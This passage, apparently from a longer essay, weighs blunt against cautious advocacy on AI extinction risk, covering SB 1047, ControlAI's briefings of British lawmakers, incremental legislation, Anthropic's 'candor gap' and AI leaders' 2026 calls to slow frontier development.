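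Much of the dispute was therefore about what a bill is for. People who expect useful laws to accumulate will want a bill that passes, while those who think only a shutdown would be enough may prefer an honest bill that fails, because a modest success is worth little to them and a misleading one may do harm. Another participant thought any bill should have been stronger and clearer, accepted that such a bill wasn't politically feasible, and concluded that having no bill would have been better than what happened.

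### Was 2023 too early?

The friend who had worked on SB 1047 later helped Soares choose which endorsements would impress people in Washington, and said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" the friend's model of the Overton window. But the friend still wasn't sure the bill should have been bolder, since courage that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023, when the drafting began.

One commenter agreed with Soares about the present but with his friend about the past. The commenter had co-written a report on AI, mostly in 2023, and met so much resistance behind the scenes to words like "extinction" and even "AGI" that pushing further would have been counterproductive. By 2025, the commenter was finding entire government offices that took AGI seriously, whereas in 2023 finding even one person who did would have been lucky.

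Shlegeris attributed the change almost entirely to improvements in AI. Soares thought that was only part of it. Congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, he said, and the dinner took place before two widely noticed AI releases, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's model. He gave much of the credit to people who had spent years presenting legislators with blunt arguments and worrying demonstrations. If Shlegeris is right, careful advocates lost little by waiting, because advances in AI were going to persuade people anyway, whereas Soares's account implies that they were waiting for a change that other people were making sacrifices to bring about.

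Another reader warned that the Overton window can move back. The reader argued that Greta Thunberg's "How dare you" speech had an effect in 2019 but would not be possible now. An advocate who waits for a view to become respectable could therefore wait too long and miss the period when it is.

### Briefing British lawmakers

The campaign group ControlAI has since tried candour on a larger scale. Gabriel Alfour (2026) writes in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* that many experts had warned the group that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation, and had recommended "current issues" instead. ControlAI cold-emailed politicians and then briefed them in person on those subjects anyway. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign. In January 2026, the House of Lords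 held two debates, one on extinction risk from AI and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

Alfour divides the work into getting attention, giving information, persuading and prompting action, and says that persuasion is the easiest of the four. Most lawmakers he met had never heard of the danger. On this account, advocates who worry about the Overton window have misdiagnosed the problem, because nobody can find an idea too weird before hearing it. *Saying that it's unfeasible will tend to make it more unfeasible*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that calling a policy hopeless can help to make it so, although the discussion there also recognises that advocates need accurate judgements of what is politically possible.

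ControlAI's figures are better evidence than Soares's endorsements because the group reports roughly how many people it briefed, up to three-quarters of whom gave their support. Lawmakers who accept a meeting after a cold email are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore it, but their support is still evidence against the experts' claim that politicians could not be receptive to this message.

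It is less clear whether they will do anything about it. A critic counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters. The other supporters sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the 35 at random. One had given a speech on superintelligence, and the others had either said nothing about AI or talked about subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. Recently, 33 MPs had signed an unrelated motion critical of AI, which suggested that it wasn't hard to get 35. Alfour answered that he had been showing that the warnings about the Overton window were wrong, not giving a full report on the group's impact.

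ControlAI's experience is strong evidence against the belief that a politician will throw out anyone who mentions extinction. It is only weak evidence that candour gets laws passed, and the critic wanted to know whether it does before accepting Alfour's harsh judgement of more cautious organisations. Another reader thought that politicians willing to sign a vague statement would still need persuading to vote for a law that stops people making a great deal of money.

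### In defence of small requests

Trevor Levin argued for restraint in 2024 in *tlevin's Shortform*. He thought that AI safety advocates relied too heavily on the image of the Overton window, which encourages them to believe that pushing hard on one side must move it. He argued that pushing can backfire, because a radical proposal may make its supporters, their allies and their other ideas look unreasonable. He called this poisoning the well. Policymakers have little time, so they judge proposals quickly by signs of credibility and consensus.

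Levin preferred a ratchet, in which each small, useful law is hard to reverse and leaves advocates with less to ask for. His example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report on their most powerful models. He reasoned that the government would then have an office with the staff and legal authority to collect this information, and that a later law could expand it. But such steps can be reversed, as Donald Trump showed by revoking the order in January 2025.

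One person replied that they had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. The policymakers disliked visitors who were uninformed or rude, wasted their time, or didn't understand how slowly government works, but none complained about radical ideas. Levin answered that more radical proposals make those faults more likely, because they are harder to explain well and usually involve more complicated procedures. He also said he regularly heard people cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which they remember for "bombing datacenters", as evidence that people worried about AI are extreme or socially clumsy. Policymakers may also be too polite to tell one advocate that the last one sounded mad.

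A person with long experience in Washington disagreed with Levin for a different reason. They argued that Congress now passes few laws and the ones it passes tend to be very large, so asking for small ones may no longer be the practical choice.

Levin accepted that the choice depends partly on time. Suppose an advocate's preferred policy has a 2% chance of passing if she asks for it outright. She could instead pursue it through three smaller laws, each with a 40% chance of passing once the previous one has. Her chance of getting all three is 0.4³, or about 6%, which is three times as high. But if each law takes two years, she needs six years, and someone who expects a catastrophe in three should ask for the whole policy outright. Levin thought even five years was long enough to make small steps worthwhile. Much of the quarrel between careful and blunt advocates may therefore be about when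 superintelligence will arrive, and very little of it about politicians.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) offers a newer argument for restraint. It suggests that a technical community focused on existential risk raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to channel people's fear and anger into politics. In this account, an attack that some opponents of AI celebrated, and that AI safety insiders condemned, may have been a foreseeable result. The argument concerns the harm an alarming message can do when people believe it, not the speaker's credibility.

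A broad coalition would presumably have to start from worries that people already have, such as jobs or deepfakes, and some advocates have tried that. In the thread about Soares's essay, a former sceptic of leading with extinction described how PauseAI had looked for allies among people with other complaints. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, and "literally" nobody responded. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The former sceptic had expected recruits to become concerned about extinction later, as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animal welfare, but hardly any recruits arrived. PauseAI's protests now raise extinction even when they are about something smaller, such as a company breaking a promise. PauseAI's experience is in some tension with the survey in which Trippenbach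 and colleagues found extinction the least mobilising message, though agreeing with a message in a survey takes much less effort than turning up to a protest.

### The candour gap

In spring 2026, Rob Bensinger accused Anthropic, and the funders and effective altruists close to it, of a culture of "caginess" and "soft-pedaling" that had made it harder for society to understand the danger. Scott Alexander objected that Bensinger's targets had been quite open. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

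Bensinger replied that he was asking whether a company's average statement, weighted by how visible the company makes it, would inform someone who knew nothing, and that finding an alarming quotation wasn't enough to show this. Amodei had given his 25% figure in an interview when asked. But to lawmakers he had described long-term risks as abstract and distant, and suggested it might be best "to approach them indirectly" through more imminent ones. Bensinger thought nobody who expected powerful AI within a few years could call its dangers distant. He called the difference between Anthropic's usual message and the scariest paragraphs of Amodei's essays a "candor gap".

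Weighting statements by visibility is a good idea, because an organisation can tell the truth to anyone who asks and still make sure that few people hear it. The robustness researcher's three answers don't cover this form of reticence.

Outsiders can measure what people say much more easily than what they believe, so those who think others are hiding their fear can easily mistake a moderate opinion for concealment. Alexander argued that Amodei doesn't say the situation is hopeless without a pause because he doesn't think so, which would make the gap a disagreement and not a failure of candour. Bensinger answered that he had never asked Anthropic to say that, but he apologised for wording his original accusation sloppily. Shlegeris showed him that he had also misjudged the philosopher Will MacAskill. Bensinger had taken a review by MacAskill to mean that he wasn't too worried and thought the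 leading companies sensible. Shlegeris understood MacAskill to put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5%, to consider that risk far too high, and to think the companies reckless.

### Who can steer the Overton window?

Bensinger had mocked effective altruists for playing "eleven-dimensional chess with the Overton window". David Manheim developed the remark into a general argument in *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* (2026). He accepts that some views are harder to voice than others and that this changes over time, but he denies that advocates can predict how their words will affect this.

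To plan such a move, an advocate would have to know which audiences matter, who will pass her words on, how opponents will reinterpret them, and how all these people, who are making plans of their own, will react to one another. People think they can do this because successes are easy to explain afterwards and clever slogans that failed are rarely written about.

One of Manheim's examples is "Defund the police", the slogan that American activists adopted in 2020. Some hoped that an extreme demand would make moderate reforms look reasonable. Instead, Republicans attached the slogan to every Democrat they could, and moderates, most of whom had never supported the idea, spent two years disowning it. Extreme agendas also failed to help moderates in the radical flank experiments described earlier.

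His other example is AI risk. For years, many effective altruists emphasised nearer harms and said "global catastrophes" when they meant extinction, which he admits doing himself. Then the technology improved abruptly, the public became interested almost overnight, and people outside the movement began talking about extinction without the careful preparation. In his view, the years of patience changed how the movement talked but did not move the window. He grants that the credibility the movement built in those years probably helped.

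He also points out that nobody can refute a decision to wait. The time is never quite right, and fear is easy to mistake for prudence. He usually advises people to say what they believe, or else to say openly that they won't discuss it.

One reader told Manheim that strategy and sincerity are hard to tell apart. Some people who said "Defund the police" meant it, the reader argued, and would have felt a milder slogan misrepresented them. The reader added that everyone chooses words for their effect, as Soares and Yudkowsky do when they say AI is "grown, not crafted", and feared that arguments about who is being strategic would replace arguments about who is right. Manheim replied that he was criticising a method for failing, and wasn't accusing anyone who hadn't openly described using it.

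Another answer, from a discussion of Washington politics, is that policymakers know advocates try to shift the Overton window gradually, and usually go along with it if the advocates admit it. The conservative legal movement and the renewable energy movement both worked this way. An advocate could then tell an official that she wants an international ban but has come to ask for a reporting requirement. This would meet both Soares's test and Levin's, and would be much less fishy than making the request alone.

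Manheim's essay also has limited force against weirdness points. His argument is strongest against plans that depend on long chains of reactions, while Hurford's rule mostly depends on a short one, in which a listener hears something odd and trusts the speaker less. An advocate can often predict that reaction, and can see from the listener's face whether she was right. Manheim accepts that careful sequencing can work with a well-defined audience, a short causal chain and quick feedback, and he thinks that someone at a Washington think tank would have been wrong to publish anything like Yudkowsky's *Time* article. His essay therefore undermines reticence as a way to manage public opinion over several years, but not as a tactic in a single meeting.

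### Has the price fallen?

By late 2026, people with a lot to lose were saying things that the advice to MIRI would have ruled out two years earlier. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing together reduces the risk to each signatory, which helps in cases like the research group where nobody wants to speak first.

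In September, Amodei, who had once recommended approaching such risks indirectly, called for a slowdown. Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

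Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, was blunter. He told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He was speaking at a public lecture series named after Geoffrey Hinton, who told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than expected.

These speakers all had high standing, and on Hollander's theory such people lose less by deviating than others do. Their statements show that a famous scientist or chief executive can now say such things, but are weaker evidence that a junior official could, or the doctoral student who feared looking like a crackpot. They also don't show that candour reduced the social penalty for speaking this way. Blunt campaigns, a much-discussed book and far more capable AI all arrived within about two years, so Soares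 and Shlegeris could each still argue that the change supports his own explanation.

The kind of criticism advocates face has also changed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. Soares had argued that SB 1047 drew the same suspicion because it did not mention extinction, but Amodei drew it despite being much more open about the danger than the bill was. Soares could reply that a delay of 60 to 90 days is again far too small for the danger, and so looks suspicious. A simpler explanation is that Amodei runs a company that might benefit from the rules, in which case no amount of candour about AI would have satisfied Sacks. Advocates without a company avoid that charge, but opponents can accuse them of taking money instead, as Johnston's account of the September attacks on them shows.

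The requests have changed less than the warnings. Amodei opposes a general pause, and OpenAI's limits would change over time, so neither proposal is close to the worldwide shutdown that MIRI asked for in 2024. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from July 2026, discusses a detailed plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for safely getting through the arrival of superintelligence. The plan depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029, and the post describes the political conditions for one as still far off.
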